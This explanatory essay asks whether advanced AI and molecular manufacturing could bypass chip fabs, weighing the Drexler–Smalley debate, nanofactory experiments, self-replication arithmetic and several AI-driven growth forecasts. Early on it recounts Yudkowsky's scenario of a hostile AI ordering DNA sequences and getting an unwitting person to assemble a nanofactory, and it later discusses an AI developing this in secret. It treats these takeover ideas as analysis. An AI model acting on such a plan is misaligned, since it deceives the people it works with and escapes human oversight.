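Molecular manufacturing would not need a fab or its lithography machines. Machines smaller than a bacterium would build small parts by positioning reactive molecules so that they bond at chosen places, then join the parts into products. These products could include computers and more such machines.

Nobody has built a machine for molecular manufacturing, so the case for it rests on physical theory, a comparison with living cells, and claims about what a very capable AI could work out. The strongest claim is that an AI far more capable than people could design molecular machines that make computers, and that whoever controlled those machines would need neither fabs nor ASML.

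### From Drexler to Yudkowsky

In a 1981 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could build molecular machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision, "sidestepping obstacles facing conventional microtechnology". He thought this could lead to great advances in computing devices.

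Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* (later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*) compares chipmaking with chipping flint, because both handle atoms in bulk, whereas a molecular machine would control them individually. His main evidence is the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following instructions in RNA. But protein is a poor engineering material, since it stops working when it dries out, freezes or gets too hot. Drexler therefore proposed using protein machines to build a second generation from "tougher stuff than protein", such as diamond. His *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses the physics of that second generation and describes desktop factories that could build large products, including more factories.

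In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, claims that a sufficiently capable AI could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then gets someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a "first-stage nanofactory" that builds stronger machines. He argues that a hostile AI could kill everyone this way, but similar machines could also make computers. He once imagined the whole process taking about a week after the AI became able to predict how proteins fold.

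Applied to chips, the argument has four steps:

1. Physics allows machines that build computers, and copies of themselves, by positioning molecules.
2. A path leads to those machines from present tools, such as designed proteins or scanning probes.
3. A sufficiently capable AI can find that path with few experiments.
4. Self-copying then turns a microscopic amount of machinery into enough to make computers by the tonne.

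The conclusion depends on all four steps being true. If someone gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

### What Drexler and Smalley each established

Ribosomes already build complex molecules under the control of a program, and cells copy themselves. The dispute is over whether stiff, dry machines could do the same with diamond, metals and semiconductors.

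Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, thought molecular assemblers could not work. He and Drexler debated the question in a Chemical & Engineering News feature, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley had claimed that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat and too sticky to do so. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without help.

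Smalley then turned to enzymes. He agreed that they do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and can't make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would bring them together only where they should react. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He expected the reactions that work reliably to form "a very, very short list".

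Smalley's objection about fingers didn't apply to Drexler's designs, which didn't use them. His claim about water was also too strong, because fabs routinely deposit silicon and metals from gases. *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reports that he wrote in 2004 that he had heard of no scientist who would endorse the water claim. But Smalley was right to ask which reactions would work. Drexler had calculated that well-chosen molecules could react reliably about a million times a second, but he had no experiments to confirm it.

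In the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Academies committee found that self-assembly, in which molecules drift together into stable structures, already works for materials and simple devices. It is poorly suited to complex products because nothing corrects the errors, so the yield falls as the number of parts rises. Drexler's factories would avoid this by controlling each step, but to make large objects they would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee concluded that the reliability of such systems is very hard to predict and that the experiments needed to support a prediction did not seem to exist. It recommended doing those experiments.

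### Moving single atoms

One possible starting point for molecular manufacturing is the scanning probe microscope, which moves a very sharp needle across a surface. In 1990 IBM researchers used one to arrange xenon atoms into the company's initials. A University of Illinois group later developed a method closer to chipmaking. They covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, then used an electric current from the needle to remove chosen atoms, which exposed those sites to further chemical reactions. In 2004 an Australian team used this method to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The National Research Council saw "no fundamental physical barrier" to lithography at this scale.

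The main obstacle is speed. The surface of a 300 mm wafer has about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ silicon atoms. One needle removing 1,000 hydrogen atoms a second would take about 1.5 million years to clear a tenth of the surface for a single layer. Finishing the layer in an hour would take 13 billion needles, or 13 million if each removed a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler assumed for the arms in one of his designs.

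The committee calculated that atomic-scale lithography would reach industry in about 40 years if the smallest printed dimension kept halving every five years. Progress has been slower. Fabs then made wires 90 nanometres wide, and chipmakers are now aiming for lines of 10 or 11 nanometres (a pitch of 20 to 22 nanometres), which is about three halvings in 20 years. At that pace, industry would reach atomic dimensions in the late 2050s. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still described the field as at an early stage, with mostly specialised uses.

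### Designed proteins

Protein design has advanced much faster. In 1986 Drexler wrote that even the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now does this accurately for many proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. Yudkowsky points out that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and he was right about this.

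Proteins also avoid the shortage of needles. Freitas and Merkle (2004) put the mass of an average enzyme at about 0.1 megadaltons in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A microgram therefore contains about 6 trillion enzymes, which can all work at once.

A protein that folds as planned is still far from one that helps build a computer. Biochemists have modified a protein motor so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc restarts it. This gives them control over a molecular machine, but the motor only turns. Nobody has shown how protein machines would build the first tools that work in dry conditions and handle diamond or metal.

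Self-assembly may help chipmakers sooner inside ordinary fabs than as a way to bypass them. The National Research Council describes a polymer that forms nanometre-scale patterns by itself and aligns them with larger features made by lithography. Researchers used it to build experimental transistors. This approach still needs a fab because it only adds a step to the fab's process.

### The attempt to build with diamond

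In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined Yudkowsky's example. "Diamondoid" usually refers to stiff, cage-like molecules of carbon and hydrogen. Freitas and Merkle were leading members of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that tried to build with such materials. It planned to have large-scale parallel assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

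Almost all of its published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms are bonded to the tool, so once they have also bonded to the surface, the tool has to pull away without them. According to the calculation, pulling the atoms back off the surface takes less energy than leaving them behind. Placement failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. Two tools that touched could also fuse. Smalley had described much the same problem.

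Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant surface, so Moriarty's team would not have been able to tell whether a placement had worked. The team switched to silicon and used a needle to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guesses that, at the present rate of research, molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away, if it ever arrives.

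Readers of the post objected that the estimate has little bearing on superhuman AI. It assumes ordinary research, and titotal's discussion of AI deals mainly with the next decade and leaves out rapid self-improvement. Some also said that diamond was only an example and that Yudkowsky's argument needs just one workable route. Another reader answered that when people keep offering the same example and it fails, they should become at least a little less confident in the general claim. This answer is stronger for chips than for Yudkowsky's original subject, because the engineered bacteria that several readers suggested as a substitute for diamond machines would not replace an AI chip.

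One reader noticed that designing molecular machines may take far more computing power than exists today, and that molecular machines might be the only way to get that power. An AI that designed a replacement for fabs would also have to run on chips made in fabs.

### Can calculation replace experiment?

The main disagreement is about how many experiments an AI would need. Yudkowsky argues that a smarter system can learn from less evidence. In theory, each bit of new information can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities. Picking the right design out of 10³⁰ therefore takes about 100 bits, and a one-megabyte microscope image contains 8 million bits. Human scientists extract only a small part of the information in their measurements.

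Drexler's work adds the better argument that engineers can choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. Explaining how natural proteins fold is hard because evolution did not select them for predictability, but someone designing a new protein can restrict the search to shapes that fold reliably. An AI could similarly avoid every reaction it was unsure about and use stiff parts with wide safety margins. It would need to understand only enough chemistry to find one set of parts that works.

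The first objection to molecular manufacturing is the amount of computation it requires. The equations of quantum mechanics are well known, but describing the exact state of 300 particles that each have two possible states takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations, which are often very good, but they can't always tell in advance where an approximation will fail. The germanium tool, for example, succeeded once in five attempts in the first simulation. In a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe, though one reader suggested a physical reason why that result could be right. An experiment would settle the matter, but nobody has been able to do it.

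A calculation also leaves out whatever the designer didn't think of. Moriarty's team had to stop because it could not image a surface, a problem that no amount of work on the tool's design would have revealed. Samples get contaminated, and stray hydrogen can ruin a tool. The 100 bits are enough only if the correct explanation is among those the AI is considering and the AI can work out what each one predicts.

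Both sides can cite AlphaFold. It solved a problem that biochemists had struggled with for decades, without simulating the physics of folding in detail. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Nobody has a similar dataset on reactions between positioned molecules, so an AI would first have to produce one.

Suppose the path from proteins to computer-making machines has ten stages, and each experiment takes a week because someone has to make the molecules, ship them and test them. The path would take almost four years if each stage needed 20 experiments in a row, and 20 weeks if each needed two. These numbers are invented, and ten stages may be far too few. An AI that was good at choosing experiments, with a robotic laboratory to run many at once, could probably cut the time a great deal. Cutting it to a single week would require nearly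 every design to work on the first attempt, and even chipmakers, who have decades of data on their own processes, still need test wafers.

### From a microgram to a tonne

Molecular manufacturing can be cheap only if the machines copy themselves or multiply in some similar way, according to the Foresight Institute. If the total mass doubles at regular intervals, then

number of doublings = log₂(final mass ÷ starting mass)

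A tonne is 10¹² micrograms, so growing from a microgram to a tonne takes about 40 doublings. Reaching about 30 tonnes, the weight of the 231,000 blank wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI chips, takes only five more.

The time per doubling and the time needed to get the first working machine matter far more. The last column of the table assumes that the first microgram takes ten years to develop.

| Time per doubling | 40 doublings | Total with ten years of development |
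|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 hours | 10.0 years |
| 1 day | 40 days | 10.1 years |
| 1 week | 9 months | 10.8 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 years | 13.3 years |
| 1 year | 40 years | 50 years |

The 15-minute figure comes from a design Drexler presented in a course at Stanford in 1988. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a tube about 650 nanometres long, with two arms and about a billion atoms. Each arm would handle about a million atoms a second, so a copy would take less than 15 minutes, and one machine could become trillions in a little over ten hours. A trillion of them would weigh about 17 milligrams. Drexler called such machines useful "thought experiments" and expected specialised factory equipment to be more efficient.

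*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) points out that fast copying is physically possible, since some bacteria double in hours. But Drexler's design can tolerate almost no errors. Suppose a single misplaced atom ruins a copy, each attempt takes 15 minutes, and working machines never wear out.

| Misplaced atoms | Copies that work | Time per doubling | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
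| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 16 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 37% | 33 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% | 159 days | 17 years |

A tenfold increase in errors hardly affects the growth, but a hundredfold increase practically stops it. Drexler's designs include spare parts, which would allow a higher error rate but also give the machines more atoms to place.

Supplying energy fast enough becomes a problem near the end. If placing each pair of carbon atoms used the 5 electronvolts that titotal gives for pulling the tool away, a tonne would take about 20 billion joules, or 5.6 megawatt-hours, which is cheap. But if the mass doubled every 15 minutes, the machines would have to place the last half-tonne in 15 minutes, which would take about 11 megawatts and require a way to remove the heat. The machines would also need a steady supply of suitable molecules. Large-scale production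 would therefore still depend on power lines, cooling and chemical plants, unless the machines first built replacements for them.

### Possible, soon or sudden

Known physics probably permits some form of molecular manufacturing. Cells already do it with protein, and neither Smalley nor the National Research Council identified a law that forbids it with other materials. It is much less certain that molecular machines could make computers as quickly and reliably as Drexler calculated. They would also have to make a new kind of computer, because ordinary silicon transistors stop working near atomic dimensions.

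Building such a system within a decade is much harder. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the researcher Ben Snodin guessed a 4 to 5 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, though he stressed that the guess was unstable. The same article adds that automated science could shorten the time considerably. EUV is a rough comparison. ASML took 22 years from the start of its programme to a product, and other researchers had already printed images with EUV before it began. If AI made a programme of that length five times as fast, it would still take more than four years, and molecular manufacturing is at an earlier stage than EUV was when ASML started.

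Developing molecular manufacturing in secret would be even harder. The AI would have to order molecules from outside companies and rely on people who didn't know what they were building, so it could run far fewer experiments than a chipmaker or a government with its own laboratories. A company that only wants more chips has no obvious reason to work in secret.

Once a working machine existed, however, growth could look sudden even if the project was public. After 30 of the 40 doublings, the microgram would have grown to only about a kilogram. The last ten would take ten months if each took a month, so chipmakers could see the change coming, but only two and a half hours if each took 15 minutes.

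## Growth models and expert estimates of the speed-up

Several researchers have estimated how fast production could grow if AI, and later robots, did most of the work. Their estimates range from slightly faster growth than today's to a doubling every few days. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about when the growth starts and what robots can do by then.

### Three feedback loops

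Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In a software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI. In a chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In a chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by doing all the work, from mining raw materials to building and running the fabs.

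The table gives the main delay in each loop, the chance that the loop could keep accelerating by itself, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. The last column is in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of sustained acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
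|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new AI | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to change the fabs and make the chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build new fabs | about 80% | about 100,000-fold on Earth |

Chip production has the best chance of accelerating, but Forethought expects it to start last. AI companies can automate software research with data from their own offices. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice at other companies, so it is harder for AI companies to collect. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. Anyone who wanted fast progress would work first on the feedback loops with short delays, and turn to fabs when those gains ran out.

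By then, AI might be far better than it is today. In Forethought's fastest scenario, the software loop runs for several months and produces an AI that finds ways to build fabs much faster, so the production loop is fast from the start. In the slowest scenario, software and chip research don't accelerate by themselves, and progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because everyone has to wait for new fabs.

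Some steps in the production loop take longer than others. Assembling a fab from finished parts, for example, takes less time than building the tools used to make the machines that produce EUV machines. Forethought doubts that the slowest step will determine the overall speed. It expects AI to automate the quick steps first, which would lead to better AI that would then shorten the slow ones. It also argues that slow steps often contribute little to progress, but its examples come from software and chip research, where designers can improve a chip without waiting for a new material. Equipment production is different because ASML can't ship a machine without its mirrors.

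### Twice the robots, twice the output

A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. Research often doesn't meet this condition because the easy discoveries come first, so twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries.

Forethought gives chip production the highest chance of acceleration because doubling the robots and factories doubles what they can produce. If 1,000 robots and their factories can make another 1,000 robots in a year, then 2,000 robots with twice as many factories can make 2,000. The number of robots doubles every year, and any improvement in the robots makes it double faster. Scarce minerals could slow this growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

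This reasoning assumes that everything else doubles too. Twice as many robots can't make twice as many EUV mirrors if Zeiss has the same number of machines for coating and measuring them. The loop works only once robots can make every kind of machine in the supply chain, or once people make the remaining ones fast enough. Forethought's 80 per cent estimate also leaves out regulation and conflict, and would be lower if it included them.

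The chip industry already has a weaker loop like this, because engineers design new chips on computers that run on earlier ones. One entrant in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest noted that the industry has grown faster than the world economy for decades without growing explosively. But people supplied the labour throughout those decades, and the entrant accepted that AI might replace labour much more effectively than earlier computers did. The entrant also saw specialised hardware as a serious obstacle, since owners can't easily move it to other work.

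### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of physical production into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally molecular manufacturing takes over.

In the first stage, workers might wear phones so that an AI can watch the job through the camera and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar think this could cause a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Their estimate multiplies three factors: workers become about twice as productive, companies become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. The factor of three comes from comparing the best companies with average ones.

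That comparison doesn't suit chipmaking very well, because TSMC and ASML are already among the best companies. Without the factor of three, the gain falls to about fourfold. Extra workers would also need machines to work with. They could hook up more tools on a building site, but they couldn't make a lithography machine expose wafers faster.

In the second stage, growth depends on how long robots and factories take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. The first compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

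doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value it adds in a year

American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, they would take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better control by AI could make this two to four times as fast, so they estimate a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the most productive people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the maker can use existing factories. Owners normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, and if the number of robots had to double within one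 year, they would have to recover the whole cost in that year. Building very quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. If AI also replaced the engineers and managers who now account for part of a robot's cost, the estimate might fall to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and have more confidence in the first method. In one place they say the number of robots would first double in about a year, and in another they say "a few years". Over six years, the number of robots would grow 64-fold if it doubled every year, but fourfold if it doubled every three years.

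Both methods also measure machines by their price, which is a problem for chips because machines of equal price can't necessarily make the same things. Car factories, for example, can't make EUV mirrors.

### How building time slows the loop

Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time as a minor correction, because determined builders have finished some complex factories in under a year. No one has built a leading-edge fab that quickly, and a simple model shows how much the longer construction time matters.

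Suppose that factories and robots produce *a* times their own value in new capital each year, that all of it goes into further growth, and that a new factory starts working L years after its owner pays for it. The factories that open today then depend on what the economy could afford L years ago, when it was smaller. The growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g.

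| Building time (L) | Doubling time if capital reproduces its value in one year (a = 1) | Doubling time if it does so in six months (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 0.35 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

Cutting construction time from four years to two shortens the doubling time from 2.3 years to 1.6, a slightly larger reduction than doubling the factories' productivity would bring. In a feedback loop, faster construction raises the growth rate permanently rather than giving a one-time gain. Higher productivity can't fully make up for slow construction. If construction takes four years, even capital that reproduces its value ten times a year needs about a year to double.

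The model treats all capital alike, but some factories would open within months and others after years. The late ones might make parts that the early ones need.

### How fast the loop could become

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production has to double before the cost halves. It takes 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, it took only 0.2 doublings, but they regard this as an exception. They expect 1 to 5 doublings for robots. Each time the cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many robots, so the doubling time halves too.

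The next table applies this to a 100,000-fold increase in production, Forethought's limit for chips made with energy available on Earth. That increase takes 16.6 doublings, and the first is assumed to take a year. The last column uses a minimum of six months per doubling, an invented figure, to represent work that can't be sped up, such as processing wafers and testing finished tools.

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Years to grow 100,000-fold | Years if no doubling takes less than six months |
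|---|---|---|
| The cost never falls | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

The result depends heavily on how quickly costs fall unless there is a minimum, in which case total growth takes nine to eleven years in all three cases where costs fall. So the shortest possible time to build and start up a fab could matter more than how fast robots improve.

Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction rates to estimate how fast doubling could eventually become. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. They also calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people have made so far. If costs kept falling along the way, the doubling time would drop to days or even hours before energy ran short. They warn that this could fail if one kind of machine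 or factory improved much more slowly than the rest. EUV optics are an obvious candidate. Forethought also accepts that a computer chip, which can run any software, may take longer to make than a fruit fly's brain.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for Samsung's fabs made a much lower estimate. In that estimate, if an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrived tomorrow, capacity for leading-edge chips (7 nanometres and below) would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year instead of 14 per cent.

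| | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 14% a year | 1.48 times | 1.93 times |
| Growth of 16.8% a year | 1.59 times | 2.17 times |
| Growth of 18.2% a year | 1.65 times | 2.31 times |

After five years, chipmakers would have at most 20 per cent more capacity than without the AI. The engineer meant the estimate to apply only to the next two or three years, when the difference would be at most 11 per cent.

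The engineer gives four main reasons:

- ASML and its suppliers would still need time to make parts, assemble machines and test them.
- Engineers would still have to run real wafers to raise the yield, which has taken one to two years at leading-edge fabs.
- Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment tests run for weeks or months.
- Crews would still have to do the physical construction, although better planning could save three to six months.

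The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would hardly change the result. Specialised machines already move and process the wafers in a modern fab, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause huge losses, so owners would test robots for months before trusting them. The engineer also thinks companies can train technicians quickly, in as little as 8 to 10 weeks for entry-level jobs.

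This is a good argument about robots inside a finished fab. It covers much less about robots at toolmakers, their suppliers and factories that make more robots, where Forethought expects the loop to come from. It also covers technicians more than the welders and pipefitters whom fab builders describe as scarce.

The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident about the obstacles but calls the growth figure a guess. The engineer did not calculate the range of 16.8 to 18.2 per cent from the list of obstacles. Saving three to six months on construction, for instance, would not by itself raise the growth rate.

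Several developments would change the engineer's mind. One is a rise in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would take growth of about 75 per cent a year, which is within the range that wartime manufacturers achieved, but ASML plans to make only about 110 machines in 2028. Another is simulations that predict yield without test wafers, and a third is a replacement for EUV that companies could soon make in large numbers. The engineer also mentions concrete that hardens in hours, although this would save only weeks on a fab. Evidence that automation has removed the need for physical trials in the past, perhaps in aerospace or drug development, would count too. The engineer sees no plausible route to any of the technical breakthroughs.

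### Is 14 per cent the right starting point?

The 14 per cent figure comes from SEMI. According to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025), SEMI expected capacity at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. SEMI had forecast growth of 16 per cent for 2025.

Capacity for the newest processes should grow much faster. SEMI expected capacity at 2 nanometres and below to rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028, or more than 35 per cent a year. Some of that increase may come from converting older production lines, which would add little to total capacity. But AI chips tend to move to newer processes, so the 14 per cent figure may understate the growth that matters for AI.

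The forecast also dates from June 2025, before ASML announced its latest expansion plans. SEMI now expects spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs to pass $150 billion for the first time in 2027 and reach $172 billion in 2029.

The stock of EUV machines is already growing faster than 14 per cent a year, at about 23 per cent, according to figures that Kandek (2026) took from Patel's interview.

But wafer output can grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer chips often need more EUV exposures per wafer. If exposures per wafer rose by 8 per cent a year, 23 per cent more machines could process only about 14 per cent more wafers (1.23 ÷ 1.08 = 1.14), and the two growth rates would match.

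The speed of the machines also matters. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) used an SK hynix order worth about $8 billion to estimate that EUV machines process fewer than 100 wafers an hour in practice. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that Samsung, TSMC and Intel have agreed to a change that could raise chip production on ASML's newest machines by 40 per cent.

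Spending on equipment is an even poorer guide to the number of wafers. SEMI (2026) expects memory makers to spend 29 per cent more on equipment in 2026 and a further 11 per cent in 2027, while their capacity rises only from 4.1 to 4.2 million wafers a month. Much of the money probably goes into making better memory on about the same number of wafers.

In the engineer's estimate, the choice of baseline growth rate can matter more than the boost from AI. If leading-edge capacity were already growing by 20 per cent a year, it would increase 2.49-fold in five years without AI, more than the 2.31-fold increase in the engineer's best case. Applying the same proportional boost to this higher baseline would give growth of 24 to 26 per cent a year, or a 2.9- to 3.2-fold increase over five years.

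### What Epoch AI's staff expect

In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, described what they thought was most likely to happen over the next 15 years if present trends continued and governments didn't intervene. They expected AI to be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by 2034 or 2035. One of them gave a 90 per cent range from 2027 to about 2050.

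They think the economy could then grow by about 10 per cent a year even without robots. They estimate that Americans spend about 30 per cent of their working time on tasks that can be done entirely remotely, so AI alone could automate a good deal of work. Much faster growth would probably require robots, although better AI research might make robots cheaper sooner than they expect.

The two also discussed AI that guides unskilled workers through difficult jobs, much like Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. One speaker thought this might raise robot production by about 50 per cent but not much more, because factories would still have the same machines. The other thought it could allow billions of people to do skilled work and make robots much cheaper. For EUV machines, the more cautious view seems more accurate, since suppliers lack specialised equipment as well as skilled staff.

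Once robots can help build robots, their numbers could grow very quickly. In the speakers' example, a robot costs $100,000 and companies increase their spending about tenfold each round, because the previous round made money and showed that another would be worthwhile. The world would have 100 million robots about three years after the first 10,000. That requires numbers to grow more than 20-fold a year, while the fastest-growing wartime industry in Denain and Rivière's study, synthetic rubber, grew less than fivefold a year.

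Denain and Rivière themselves expect far fewer robots, partly because they mostly leave out robots that build robots. They also base their estimate on actual factories and parts, whereas the podcast example is based mainly on how much companies would want to spend.

One Epoch AI speaker's median forecast was perhaps a decade later than this most likely scenario. The most likely path can be faster than the median because there are more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

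Progress in AI might also depend much less on fabs than these models assume. One speaker argued that if AI researchers don't need growing amounts of computing power for experiments, automating their work could lead to superintelligence almost immediately, using chips companies already had. Companies might still want more fabs afterwards, but they would have a far more capable AI to plan them.

### Where the estimates really disagree

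| Source | What AI can do | Robots | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiMedia, reporting SEMI's forecast | No special assumption | No | 2024–2028 | Leading-edge capacity grows 14% a year |
| Samsung engineer | All digital office work at ten times human speed | Make little difference | Next 2–3 years | Leading-edge capacity grows 16.8–18.2% a year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, first stage | Direct human workers | Not needed | No date | Physical output rises about tenfold, once |
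| Davidson and Hadshar, second stage | Control robots as well as people control their bodies | Do all physical work | No date | First doubling of robots takes about a year, later ones days or weeks |
| Forethought | All work in chip production | Do all physical work | Until physical limits | 80% chance of acceleration, up to 100,000-fold growth on Earth |
| Epoch AI, before robots | All cognitive tasks | Few | About 2035 | Economy grows about 10% a year |
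| Epoch AI, with robots | All cognitive tasks | Help to build more robots | About 2038 | 100 million robots or more |
| Denain and Rivière | Control robots in most manual tasks | Rarely build robots | End of 2030 | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, perhaps 5–10 million |

These estimates measure wafer capacity, robots, effective compute or the size of the economy, not the time needed to build one fab. Those quantities can grow at very different rates, so doubling the number of robots might increase chip production only slightly if most of the robots worked in warehouses.

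Some of the results are also compatible. Leading-edge capacity could grow by 18 per cent a year until the mid-2030s, as the Samsung engineer's figures suggest, and then start doubling every year or two once robots can do all the physical work. The AI in the engineer's estimate also works ten times as fast as people but isn't necessarily more inventive, whereas Forethought's production loop may start after a long period of automated research, which could have changed both the tools and the way companies build fabs.

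Other disagreements are about facts. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed workers to produce ten times as much, while one of the Epoch AI speakers expects robot production to rise by about half. A toolmaker could test this by giving some of its crews AI guidance and comparing their output with that of other crews using the same machines. The Samsung engineer thinks training can soon relieve a shortage of technicians, while several fab builders regard skilled labour as one of their main constraints. They could both be right, because running a fab and building one require different workers.

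The largest factual disagreement is about whether general-purpose robots can make the specialised equipment that chip factories need. Forethought assumes they eventually will. The Samsung engineer expects precision suppliers to remain slow, at least for the next few years. A robot that assembles other robots would be weak evidence that robots can make this equipment, because humanoids need far less precise parts than EUV machines do. A robot-run workshop would be better evidence if it made EUV mirrors and the instruments for measuring them, and then equipped a second workshop.
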